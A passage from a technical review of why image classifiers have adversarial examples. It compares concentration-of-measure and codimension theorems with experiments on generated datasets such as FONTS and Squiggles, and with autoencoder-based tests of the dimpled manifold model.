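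For n = 500, an error rate of 1 per cent gives a distance of about 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in ten million raises this only to 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues compared the bound with 60 networks of three designs, including one with 29 million parameters. The average distance to the nearest error they could find was always close to the bound, but the comparison included only networks with enough errors to measure by random sampling.

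They concluded that the only way to make a model robust on this dataset is to reduce its error rate, and that adversarial examples have no feature that would reveal tampering. A detector that measures distance from the manifold would return zero for every error their attack found.

### The sphere has only one direction off it

A sphere in 500 dimensions has an intrinsic dimension of 499 and a codimension of 1. Natural images have a low intrinsic dimension, perhaps 20, and a high codimension. The n in the theorem is one more than the sphere's intrinsic dimension, so a fair comparison with images should use a small n. An error rate of 1 per cent gives a distance of about 0.10 for n = 500 but about 0.52 for n = 20, which is more than a third of the typical distance between two random points on the sphere.

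CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a typical image is roughly 14 from the average image in L2 distance. If the images were spread evenly over a sphere of that radius in all 3,072 dimensions, a classifier with a 1 per cent error rate would have an average distance of at most 0.6 from an image to the nearest error, well within the usual attack budget of up to 1.74. On a 20-dimensional sphere of the same radius, the limit rises to about 7. Errors could still be much closer than that, but concentration of measure on the manifold would not explain why.

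Gilmer and colleagues found the same slack in MNIST. They cut the space perpendicular to the direction in which the digits vary most, creating an error set that contains 1 per cent of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59. The average distance to an error was 1.3 for an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent, and about 5.0 for an adversarially trained one with an error rate of 1.4 per cent. The second network was far more robust despite making twice as many ordinary mistakes, so robustness on MNIST depends on more than the error rate, unlike on the spheres, where the error rate nearly determines it.

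### Independent coordinates and spread-out classes

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument from spheres to any concentrated distribution. It defines a concentration function α(b), the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from a set holding at least half the probability. If a classifier's error rate exceeds α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. Otherwise, at least half of all inputs would lie farther than b from every error. The errors would then all lie farther than b from that half, so their share could be at most α(b). A second, similar step extends the result from half of all inputs to nearly all of them.

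What drives this bound is the number of directions in which inputs vary independently. For inputs with n independent coordinates, at least

1 − e^(−b²/n)/μ

of them can reach an error if the attacker changes b coordinates by any amount, where μ is the error rate. With 3,072 coordinates and an error rate of 1 per cent, changing about 170 coordinates suffices for 99 per cent of inputs. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) strengthens this kind of result by giving attacks that find the errors in polynomial time. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether natural images are concentrated.

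Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, don't require independence. They consider images with n pixel values between 0 and 1, which fill a cube, and let U be the highest density that a class reaches compared with an even spread over the cube. Provided the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class, their geometric lemma implies that a random image from the class is either already misclassified or within L2 distance ε of an input with a different label, with probability at least

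1 − U · [1 − Φ(√(2π) · ε)]

(The exponent in their paper's simplified formula is twice as large as the lemma supports.) The ambient dimension n affects the result through the cube's diagonal, which is √n, so a fixed ε becomes smaller relative to the cube as n grows.

A large density U can easily make the guarantee useless. For ε = 1.74, the bracket is about 6.6 × 10⁻⁶, so the bound tells us nothing once U exceeds about 150,000. In 3,072 dimensions, a class spread evenly over a cube with sides of 0.996 instead of 1 is already denser than that. On a true low-dimensional manifold, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to thicken the manifold and make the density finite, but the attack then starts from noisy images that are already off the manifold.

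They also proved that extra pixels alone do not make a task harder to defend. If every pixel of an MNIST digit becomes a b × b block of identical pixels, the perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by a factor of b, as does the length of the image. But in their experiments, ordinary training produced more fragile networks at higher resolutions, which gives some support to the inference by Haldar and colleagues that needless resolution increases vulnerability. The training caused this fragility, since after adversarial training, doubling the resolution doubled the perturbation needed, as the theorem predicts.

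Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far easier to attack than networks trained on 56 × 56 MNIST digits, although the images have almost the same number of coordinates. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to CIFAR-10's greater variety, which lowers U. That's plausible, but CIFAR-10 classes are also harder to tell apart, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of density.

### Bounds that depend on the generator's dimension

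Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generator g turns d independent normal variables into images. If moving the latent code z by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt, and no class takes up more than half the probability, then the share of images that another generated image with a different label can be found within η of is at least

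1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2)

With η = 2L, this share is 83 per cent. Once the images are scaled to have the same average length as the latent codes, a typical image has a length of about √d, where d is the latent dimension. The required change is therefore about 2L/√d of an image's length. This bound depends on d, and its formula does not include the number of pixels.

This result counts correct changes of label as well as errors, so as an account of adversarial examples it is open to the objection that Stutz and colleagues raised elsewhere. With ten equally common classes and a latent dimension of 100, the theorem guarantees that at least a quarter of all images change label within a latent shift of 0.16, or 1.6 per cent of the typical latent length. The same guarantee holds for the true labels. The bound by Shafahi and colleagues has the same problem. Gilmer and colleagues and Mahloujifar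 and colleagues avoid it by counting only errors.

Fawzi and colleagues extend their result to human vision, arguing that if people really do resist small perturbations, a smooth generator with a very high latent dimension cannot be a correct model of natural images.

A second theorem compares attacks confined to the generator's images with unrestricted ones. Any classifier can be modified so that it first replaces each input with the nearest image the generator can produce, then classifies that image. Suppose an attacker changes the modified classifier's label by moving a generated image x to x′, and let z be the generated image nearest to x′. Since z is no farther from x′ than x is, z is at most twice as far from x as x′ is. The modified classifier gives z the same label as x′, which differs from the label of x. The smallest unrestricted attack on the modified classifier is therefore at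 least half as long as the smallest attack confined to generated images.

A much larger gap is therefore avoidable in principle, and suggests that the classifier is weak off the manifold. Fawzi and colleagues measured the gap on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, using a generator with 100 latent variables. The table gives the perturbation large enough to change the label of a quarter of the images, as a percentage of the average image length.

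| Dataset and network | Attack on the generator's manifold | Unrestricted attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.48% | 0.023% | 21 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.59% | 0.020% | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 0.83% | 0.20% | 4 |
| SVHN, LeNet | 3.3% | 0.39% | 8 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 3.1% | 1.1% | 3 |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2 |

The 2016 theorem on random subspaces implies a ratio of about 5.5 for an attacker restricted to 100 random dimensions out of 3,072. The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have ratios four or five times as large, which suggests unusual sensitivity off the manifold. The SVHN ResNets have ratios below 5.5. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 increased the unrestricted distance tenfold but the on-manifold distance by only 40 per cent, so most of its benefit came from directions off the generator's manifold. These comparisons are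 rough because the generator only approximates the real images.

The theoretical limit on robustness for CIFAR-10 was a perturbation of 10 per cent of an image's length, about 17 times what the ordinary Wide ResNet withstood even on the manifold.

### Local intrinsic dimension

Amsaleg and colleagues link vulnerability to local intrinsic dimensionality, which applies the neighbour-counting idea behind Pope and colleagues' estimates to a single point. If the number of neighbours within distance r grows as r^ℓ, the hundredth neighbour is 100^(1/ℓ) times as far away as the first, which is ten times as far for ℓ = 2 but only 1.26 times for ℓ = 20. When neighbours are at such similar distances, a relatively small shift can reorder them and mislead a system that relies on the closest ones. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (2020) confirms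 that the perturbation needed, relative to those distances, shrinks on average as ℓ rises, and gives its exact distribution.

Theorems based on concentration along the manifold don't depend on the ambient dimension, and they predict more vulnerability as the intrinsic dimension rises. If the ambient dimension stays fixed, the codimension theorems predict less vulnerability, because codimension falls as the intrinsic dimension rises.

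### Classes packed into small sets

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023), Pal, Sulam and Vidal dispute that adversarial examples are inevitable, arguing that a robust classifier can exist if the data are concentrated on sets of small volume. "Concentrated" here means that each class occupies very little of the input space. This is nearly the opposite of concentration of measure, in which every point lies near every sizeable set.

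Small volume helps by leaving room between the classes, but it does not guarantee that room, because two thin sheets can lie arbitrarily close together. If two classes occupy sets more than 2ε apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearer set withstands every perturbation of length ε. The concentric spheres have zero volume and lie 0.3 apart, so assigning each point to the nearer sphere resists any perturbation shorter than 0.15. Gilmer and colleagues' theorem does not rule out this classifier, because the theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors, and this one makes none.

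*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes a related objection to concentration arguments, which rely on most of a high-dimensional region lying close to its boundary. If natural images occupy only the middle of the region assigned to their class, they can be far from the boundary even though most of the region is close to it.

These replies establish that good classifiers may exist, but not that training will find them. The quadratic network failed to learn a perfect solution on the spheres from a million points, even though it could represent one.

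### Errors in random noise

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) apply concentration of measure to noisy images instead of natural ones. Gaussian noise varies independently in all 3,072 coordinates, so it is highly concentrated regardless of the image manifold's dimension. The errors it exposes lie off the manifold, but they are close for the same geometric reason as on the sphere.

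Start with a linear classifier and an image it labels correctly. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate causes errors at a rate μ below a half, the boundary is at a distance of exactly

−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

from the image. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, this is 0.23. A typical noise vector has a length of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54, more than 20 times as long. Only the component of the noise towards the boundary matters, and that component, with a standard deviation of 0.1, reaches 0.23 about once in a hundred draws.

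Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula still works for them. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1 per cent error rate, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most distances were close to the linear prediction. The largest deviation was in the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where errors were farther away than predicted.

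Individual images can also depart from the formula. In one ImageNet example, noise of length 31 caused the classifier to label a panda as a miniature poodle in 0.1 per cent of trials. The formula used that rate to predict a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could produce any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

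Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for every classifier. Take many noisy copies of one image, and let μ again be the share that the classifier gets wrong. The median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is then at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), with equality when the errors fill one side of a flat boundary. The five networks they tested came close to this limit. The theorem covers only distances from noisy images. For clean images, the evidence linking noise errors to adversarial examples comes from the experiments.

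Goodfellow and colleagues had found that training with noise barely helped on MNIST, but Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved adversarial robustness. They also found that adversarial training reduced errors on noisy inputs. The exception was an adversarially trained MNIST network that resisted small perturbations but did no better on noisy inputs. They attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from linear.

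Errors in noise cannot explain why the boundary is so close to the data. The earlier linear classifier, with 1,000 stuck weights of 0.1, had a boundary 0.30 from a data point. By Ford and colleagues' formula, noise with σ = 0.13 makes it err 1 per cent of the time. This classifier fits their account perfectly, yet its fragility comes almost entirely from weights in directions that the data never use. A high error rate in noise and a short distance to an adversarial example both measure the same boundary, and both are compatible with a weakness that training left or created off the manifold.

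## Experiments on artificial images whose manifold is known exactly

Nobody can measure how far a photograph lies from the true data manifold, but researchers can avoid this problem by generating the images themselves. If a program turns a list of latent variables into an image, the manifold is the set of images the program can produce. If the program is also differentiable, gradient methods can find the image on the manifold closest to any input, which gives the input's distance from the manifold. The same methods can search the latent variables for images that a classifier gets wrong.

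### Letters from a thousand fonts

Stutz and colleagues built FONTS, a dataset of artificial images whose manifold is known exactly, from the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. Their program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter at random and draws it at 28 × 28 pixels. For a given letter and font, an image has six continuous latent variables: two for shift, two for shear, and one each for scale and rotation. Stutz and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on these images and attacked 1,000 test images by projected gradient descent, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each adversarial example, they searched over the six variables for the closest image of the same letter in the same font.

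The image on the manifold closest to the adversarial example was almost always the original. The distance to the manifold was therefore nearly the full length of the perturbation, so the attack had left the manifold almost at a right angle. This strongly supports the claim that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, because it doesn't rely on an estimate of the manifold.

Random noise would give the same result, though, because only 6/784 of its squared length, or 0.8 per cent, would be tangential. The result therefore doesn't explain why the adversarial examples fool the network.

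Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the right angle. If training has made the loss constant along the manifold near x, the loss has no slope in any tangential direction, so its gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold. In practice the loss is only roughly constant, so the gradient's direction depends on how the small slopes remaining along the manifold compare with those off it.

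Stutz and colleagues repeated the measurement on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits in the style of MNIST. Its true manifold is unknown, so they approximated it around each image by the flat subspace through the image and 50 neighbours. Again the distance to the manifold was close to the full length of the perturbation. But random noise would give the same result, because a 50-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space leaves √(734/784), or about 97 per cent, of a random vector's length outside it. Adversarial examples made by a generative model provide a more informative comparison, and they lay clearly closer to the same subspace. Stutz and colleagues point out that the measurement can't be used to detect adversarial examples, because it requires the original image as well as the attacked one.

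### Attacks through the latent variables

To find adversarial examples on the manifold, Stutz and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on the latent variables instead of the pixels, changing each variable by up to 0.3. On FONTS, the attack transformed the letter without changing which letter it was. For the other datasets, they trained a separate generative model, with ten latent variables, for each class. The attacks on these datasets made recognisable changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. On-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones, even though they usually changed the pixels more.

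Stutz and colleagues then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. The success rate of the on-manifold attack fell as the test error fell. The relation was close on FONTS and EMNIST but looser on Fashion-MNIST, where the generative models produced images less like the network's real mistakes. It also held on CelebA, a set of face photographs that the network had to classify as male or female, although most of the on-manifold examples there were not very realistic. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the same mistakes that a large enough test set would contain.

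The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed with test error on any of the datasets, unless the network had undergone adversarial training. L2 attacks with lower success rates showed no clear trend either, nor did the average perturbation size on CelebA. This suggests that the result was not simply due to an attack too strong to reveal an improvement, although the attack did succeed almost every time against fully connected networks, whatever the test error. More natural data therefore corrected errors on the manifold but did not make the networks less vulnerable to ordinary attacks.

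Training on on-manifold adversarial examples also had a selective effect, improving test accuracy but not robustness to ordinary attacks. At each step, this method searches the latent variables around a training image for the version with the highest loss and trains the network on it. Test accuracy improved greatly on FONTS, especially when training images were scarce. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and smaller still on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, as the generative models became poorer approximations of the manifold. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Stutz and colleagues recovered the gain by searching over shifts, shears, scalings and rotations instead of using a generative model.

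Ordinary adversarial training lowered accuracy on FONTS, and the network needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many training images to make up for it. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the network also having to learn about perturbations that natural images never contain. This fits the causal claim, as does the finding that on-manifold training did not help against ordinary attacks. If those attacks relied mainly on movement along the manifold, correcting the errors there should have weakened them.

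Using a separate generator for each class matters in these experiments. When Stutz and colleagues used a single generator for all classes, some attacks turned a digit into a different digit, even with the latent budget reduced to 0.1, and training on the attacked images slightly reduced accuracy. The theoretical analysis in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) also counts attacks that preserve the true label separately from those that change it. It includes data generated from latent variables, but the classifiers are linear and the inputs are not images.

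### Curves that cross themselves

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) removed the uncertainty about labels with a dataset called Squiggles. Each image shows a curve, and the network must decide whether the curve crosses itself. The generator computes 100 points on the curve, then scales, centres and draws them at 60 × 60 pixels. A geometry program checks whether the line through the points crosses itself, so the label can be computed for every image on the manifold, including images produced by an attack.

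In the version they studied most, a curve is a sum of 300 sine waves with four latent variables each, or 1,200 variables in all. But the image depends only on the coordinates of the 100 points, so its intrinsic dimension is below 200, compared with an ambient dimension of 3,600.

A ResNet-34, a standard convolutional network, classified 98.75 per cent of new images correctly after training on 66 million images, each used once. This training set was about 55 times the size of ImageNet's. Accuracy was 89.35 per cent with about 33,000 training images and 97.95 per cent with two million.

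To measure how difficult an image is, Kindermans and Staats searched for the smallest latent change that alters its true label. They guided the search with a network trained on a different family of curves, so that it would be less likely to make the same mistakes as the network under study. The label changed within a latent distance of 0.01875 for about 6 per cent of ordinary images and 53 per cent of the images that the network under study misclassified. Most of that network's mistakes were therefore on curves that only just crossed or only just failed to cross.

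Next they attacked through the latent variables, recomputing the label each time. They tried nine L2 budgets from 0.01875 to 4.8, and the most effective attack, at 0.075, left accuracy at 94.8 per cent. The errors it found were closer to the true class boundary than typical images are, though not as close as the network's ordinary mistakes. Many of the errors found by the attack look ambiguous to a person.

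A pixel attack with an L2 norm of only 0.15, a change that is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86 per cent. The images on which it succeeded were about as far from the true class boundary as typical images, so the attack worked almost as well on easy curves as on difficult ones.

Kindermans and Staats are confident that nearly all these pixel attacks left the manifold, and the way the program draws images supports them. It sets every pixel more than about ten pixel-widths from the curve to exactly zero, whereas the attacks spread a checkerboard pattern widely over the image. The program cannot produce an image in which that pattern reaches the blank background. As with FONTS, this establishes the location claim for the dataset more firmly than the causal claim.

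### Budgets in different units

A latent distance of 0.075 and a pixel distance of 0.15 have no common unit, so the gap between 94.8 and 12.86 per cent doesn't directly measure how much safer the manifold is. Even the latent variables lack a common unit, since one sets the height of a wave and another its frequency, and they affect the image differently. The same is true of FONTS. In the units Stutz and colleagues use for its transformations, a change of 0.3 covers three-quarters of the range for shift but less than a tenth of the range for rotation.

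A latent budget that is too small could make the manifold look safe. Kindermans and Staats guarded against this by testing budgets that differed by a factor of 256, the larger of which visibly changed the curve. But their attack became weaker at large budgets because it often pushed the curve past the true class boundary, where the network's new label was correct.

The attack must also have missed many errors. The theorem that Gilmer and colleagues applied to spheres has a counterpart for normal variables, which extends to the 900 normal and 300 uniform latent variables used here. For a classifier with an error rate of 1.25 per cent, it implies that at least 37 per cent of images lie within a latent distance of 4.8 of an error. An ideal attack limited to that distance would therefore reduce accuracy to 63 per cent or less, but the actual attack left it above 94.8 per cent. At a distance of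 0.075, the theorem guarantees almost nothing beyond the error rate itself. The 94.8 per cent figure therefore reflects only what one attack method could find, although reaching many of the errors it missed may require perceptible changes to the image.

A fairer test would give both attacks the same pixel budget and require one of them to stay on the manifold. Some gap would remain because the restricted attack has fewer directions available. By the theorem on random subspaces, an attacker restricted to 200 of 3,600 directions needs a perturbation about √18, or 4.2, times as long. For the six continuous variables of FONTS, the factor is about 11. The pixel attack's advantage therefore comes partly from having more directions to choose from.

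### Training with pixel noise

Kindermans and Staats tested the causal claim more directly by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every pixel of the training images, which spreads the data off the manifold in all directions. The noise has a typical length of 4.8, so an attack of length 0.15 stays well inside the region the noisy data covers. Accuracy under that attack rose from 12.86 to 92.84 per cent. The remaining errors were again mostly on curves near the true class boundary.

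They take this to mean that leaving the manifold explains 92 per cent of the successful attacks. The result supports the idea that the network was fragile because training had not covered directions that lead off the manifold. But noise training changes the network everywhere, so the percentage does not measure what caused each error.

They also split the attacks on the noise-trained network into on-manifold and off-manifold components, and report that most of the effect came from the off-manifold one. Supporting the causal claim requires this kind of test, but they give no numbers and tested a network they had already made robust. The attacks on this network were concentrated on meaningful parts of the curve, so a perturbation can look meaningful and still work mainly by leaving the manifold.

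Stutz and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on random perturbations was ineffective on FONTS and EMNIST. The size of the noise relative to the attack probably explains the difference. According to Ford and colleagues' formula for a flat boundary, if a network misclassifies fewer than 3 per cent of copies of an image with added noise of standard deviation 0.08, its boundary is more than 0.15 from the image. Ordinary training on noisy images can achieve that. Stutz and colleagues drew their random perturbations from within the attack's budget of at most 0.3 per pixel. The largest distance that a 1 per cent error rate in such noise can guarantee is about 0.7, while an L-infinity attack with the same budget can have an L2 length of 8.4.

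Noise training also becomes less effective as the number of pixels grows. Kindermans and Staats doubled the resolution to 120 × 120, which quadrupled the number of pixels but left the latent variables unchanged. Test accuracy rose to 99.59 per cent, and the strongest latent attack reduced it only to 98.62 per cent. But without noise training, the network became easier to fool with pixel attacks. With noise training, accuracy was 96.50 per cent under a pixel attack of length 0.15 but 88.52 per cent at 0.30, which is the same change per pixel as 0.15 at the lower resolution.

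Higher resolution made the network more robust on the manifold and less robust off it. This is good evidence that the two weaknesses have different causes, and it fits the theorems that link vulnerability to codimension. Part of the improvement on the manifold may have occurred because crossings are easier to see in a sharper image.

Kindermans and Staats explain the weaker defence by the volume around the manifold, which grows so quickly that covering it would take far more data. Ford and colleagues' formula gives a more specific reason: if the noise remains at 0.08 per pixel, keeping a flat boundary more than 0.30 away requires an error rate in noise below about 1 in 11,000, instead of 3 per cent. Random noise seldom supplies examples of such rare errors. Kindermans and Staats expect that networks trained on a larger and cleaner version of ImageNet would still have adversarial examples.

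### Why the spheres gave a different result

An attack found on-manifold errors close to typical points on Gilmer and colleagues' concentric spheres, but on Squiggles it found few, mostly near the true class boundary. One reason is that an attacker who must stay on the manifold loses only one of 500 directions on a sphere but more than 3,400 of 3,600 on Squiggles.

The classes are also arranged differently in the two datasets. Every point on the inner sphere is equally far from the outer one, so there is no harder region where errors would cluster. In Squiggles, the two classes meet on the manifold, where a small movement of the curve creates or removes a crossing, and most errors lie near that boundary. Kindermans and Staats add that "imperceptible change" has no meaning for the spheres, because the points aren't images.

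Experiments on other generated data support the role of intrinsic dimension. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) trained networks to separate points drawn evenly from two boxes. Each box has the full dimension of the space, so a small move from a point inside it stays in the data's support. They searched for errors with an evolutionary method, which tries variations of the input without using gradients. Networks with over 99 per cent accuracy had errors near almost every test point until the training set became very large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions increased the number of training points needed for robustness almost a hundredfold, and in 500 dimensions ten million points were not enough.

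In slices through the space, those errors clustered near the edge of a class, as on Squiggles. Robustness also depended on the starting weights. After finding a robust network in 20 dimensions, Madan and colleagues retrained it from new random starting weights, and the search then succeeded on 99 per cent of points. When they kept the old starting weights and used new training data, it succeeded on 8 per cent. Leftover weights in directions without data can't explain this, because these data vary in every direction.

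They then applied the search to computer-generated pictures of 3D objects, whose latent variables describe the camera and the lights. Small camera movements caused a ResNet-18 to misclassify 71 per cent of the images it had originally classified correctly, with an average change of 1.83 per cent of the parameters' range. Lighting changes caused errors on 42 per cent, with an average change of 6.52 per cent. Transformer-based networks were more vulnerable to camera movements, which caused errors on about 85 per cent of images.

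Madan and colleagues argue that these results count against explanations that rely on leaving the training distribution. But the ResNet-18 classified only 75 per cent of ordinary test images of the same objects correctly. At that accuracy, four images drawn independently at random would include at least one error 68 per cent of the time. The closeness of the errors is still notable, because moving the camera doesn't change the object's identity. But the high success rate would be expected from Stutz and colleagues' link between test error and on-manifold attacks, and it provides little evidence about how pixel attacks fool an accurate network.

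### When the best possible classifier is known

If a generator assigns a probability to every image, researchers can calculate the best classifier, which always picks the more probable class. *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (Richardson and Weiss, 2020) does this for artificial faces and digits. Richardson and Weiss modelled each class as a set of flat, low-dimensional patches with a little noise around them, fitted the model to real images, and drew new training and test images from it.

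The best classifier's robustness depends on the noise around the patches. When the noise is equally small in every patch of both classes, almost no perturbation shorter than half the smallest distance between the classes' patches changes the best classifier's label, whatever the ambient dimension. The best classifier is fragile when one class is much thinner than the other in some direction. For example, if the two classes differ only along one direction, in which the first has a standard deviation of 0.001 and the second 1, a shift of 0.004 from the centre makes the second class more probable. The label then changes because the image has left the thin class's manifold, and the new label is correct even if a person sees no difference.

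Richardson and Weiss trained several kinds of classifier on 15 datasets with equal noise, where the best possible classifier is robust. On faces labelled as smiling or not smiling, the average L2 perturbation needed to change the classification was 3.14 for the best possible classifier and 0.86 for a convolutional network. The convolutional networks were vulnerable on all 15 datasets, and adding layers or training on up to a million images helped little. As in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's comparison with nearest-neighbour classifiers, robustness depends on the learning method as well as the codimension.

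A support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, which scores an input by its distances from training images, was far more robust. Fooling it on the smiling faces took a perturbation of 2.23, even though it was trained on the same data. The kernel's geometry may explain this robustness. If the manifold is flat, a step of length t perpendicular to it adds t² to the squared distance from every training image on the manifold. The kernel therefore reduces every training image's influence by the same proportion, so the balance between the two classes hardly changes.

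## Experiments on natural images with an estimated manifold

No program defines the manifold of natural photographs, so researchers have to estimate it. The error in the estimate can be larger than the adversarial perturbation they want to measure.

### Ways to estimate the manifold

The simplest estimate is principal component analysis, which treats the flat space along the directions of greatest variation as the manifold. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) uses these directions to describe adversarial examples, but does not claim to explain why such examples exist. However, natural images do not form a flat space. The average of two photographs lies in every flat space that contains both, but it looks like a double exposure rather than a natural image.

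Shamir and colleagues estimate the manifold with an autoencoder, which can follow a curved surface. They encode an image as k numbers, change each number slightly in turn, and decode the results. The k resulting changes in the decoded image span the estimated tangential directions. They use k = 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet, far above Pope and colleagues' highest estimates of the manifolds' dimensions, 26 and 43. If those estimates are right, most of the directions this method counts as tangential lead off the manifold.

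The autoencoder doesn't reproduce images exactly. The average L2 distance between an image and its reconstruction was 2.1 on MNIST, 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.76 on ImageNet, while the average attack lengths were 1.01, 0.30 and 0.149. The tangential directions are therefore those at the reconstruction, which is farther from the original image than the adversarial example is. Shamir and colleagues also report mean squared errors that, if taken per pixel, imply smaller distances of about 0.15, 0.55 and 3.9. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, these distances still exceed the average attack lengths.

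A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns to turn random latent codes into images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. To study a particular photograph, researchers must first find a code that reproduces it, and the match is rarely exact.

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, can estimate the direction in which the density of natural images rises fastest. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, compute this direction as (D(x, σ) − x)/σ², where D(x, σ) is the denoised version of an image x and σ is the noise level. For CIFAR-10 they set σ to 0.5, which gives noise with a typical length of about 28. The result therefore describes a heavily blurred version of the data distribution and gives little information about the manifold at the scale of an attack.

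### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues explain adversarial examples by the shape of the decision boundary. Suppose all natural images lie on a flat horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, with two classes scattered across it. In the dimpled manifold model, a trained network's boundary is nearly horizontal and stays close to the sheet everywhere, rather than forming the vertical wall between the classes that one might expect. The boundary dips slightly below the images of class 1 and rises slightly above those of class 2, so the two classes are on opposite sides.

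They argue that training produces this shape in two phases. The first, the clinging phase, brings the boundary close to the sheet. Where the untrained boundary passes well above the sheet, images of class 2 are already on the correct side, so only images of class 1 push the boundary, and they push it down. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, images of class 2 push it up. In the second phase, the dimpling phase, training bends the boundary around the images. If the network's output changes steeply perpendicular to the sheet, even a shallow dimple is enough to classify an image confidently, so the boundary doesn't have to bend sharply between neighbouring images of different classes.

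The same steepness makes attacks easy. An attacker only has to move an image a tiny distance ε to reach the boundary, and about as far again to give the wrong label high confidence. Because the boundary runs roughly parallel to the sheet, this distance should be similar for most images, and Shamir and colleagues say it is in practice. The model also explains why a perturbation that changes the label from cat to guacamole doesn't look green and mushy. The attack moves the cat image perpendicular to the sheet, not along it toward the distant images of real guacamole.

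Their explanation of why perturbations look like noise is less convincing. They point out that a random vector of length 1, perpendicular to the direction of the target class, has entries of size only about 1/√n, where n is the ambient dimension. But an attack follows the direction in which the output changes fastest, rather than a random perpendicular one, and that direction can have visible structure. An appendix gives a better explanation. An L-infinity attack changes nearly every pixel by the same amount, whereas perturbations under an L2 budget outline the object.

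To demonstrate the two phases, Shamir and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 4,000 hidden units on points from a line in the plane and from a flat sheet in three dimensions. The decision boundary first moved towards the data and then bent around the points. The set-up makes this outcome more likely. The output weights are fixed and not scaled down for the number of units, so with PyTorch's default starting weights, the untrained network would have a slope of roughly 10 to 20 perpendicular to the data. If that slope remains and training brings the outputs on the data to a magnitude of about 1, the boundary must lie within about 0.1 of the data.

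They also tracked the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary of a ResNet-50 during training. The distance fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further. This is consistent with clinging followed by dimpling, but the distance was small even at the start, and the measurement doesn't show whether the boundary follows the shape of the manifold.

### Splitting attacks with an autoencoder

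The model also predicts that attacks are roughly perpendicular to the manifold. To test this, Shamir and colleagues split L2 attacks on three datasets into tangential and normal parts. They measured how much the tangential part alone moved the output towards the wrong label, and also ran attacks restricted to tangential or normal directions. The CIFAR-10 experiments used only planes and cars, and the ImageNet ones only goldfish and white sharks. The table gives the tangential part's share of the attack's squared length, calculated from the ratios of lengths in their paper.

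| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangential directions out of all directions | 16 of 784 | 128 of 3,072 | 3,584 of 150,528 |
| Tangential share of the attack's squared length | 7.4% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Same share for random noise | 2.0% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Share of the attack's effect due to the tangential part | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Average length of an unrestricted attack | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.149 |
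| Average length of a tangential attack | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.849 |
| Average length of a normal attack | 1.05 | 0.305 | 0.152 |

The attacks were nearly perpendicular to the estimated manifold, but they were more perpendicular than random noise only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST and ImageNet, they had a larger component along the manifold than random noise would. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an exception because a linear classifier can solve it, but that would not explain the ImageNet result.

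They also applied the two parts separately, which is necessary to test the causal claim. In their examples, the normal part alone almost changed the label, while the tangential part barely affected the output. The normal part therefore causes most of the error, but this could be true of almost any network. If the output is roughly linear near the image, the shortest attack follows the gradient, and each part's share of the effect equals its share of the squared length. A network whose gradient pointed in a random direction would give tangential shares of 4.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 per cent on ImageNet, close to the measured 4 and 2 per cent. On MNIST, the measured share was 8 per cent, about four times the 2.0 per cent expected from a random direction.

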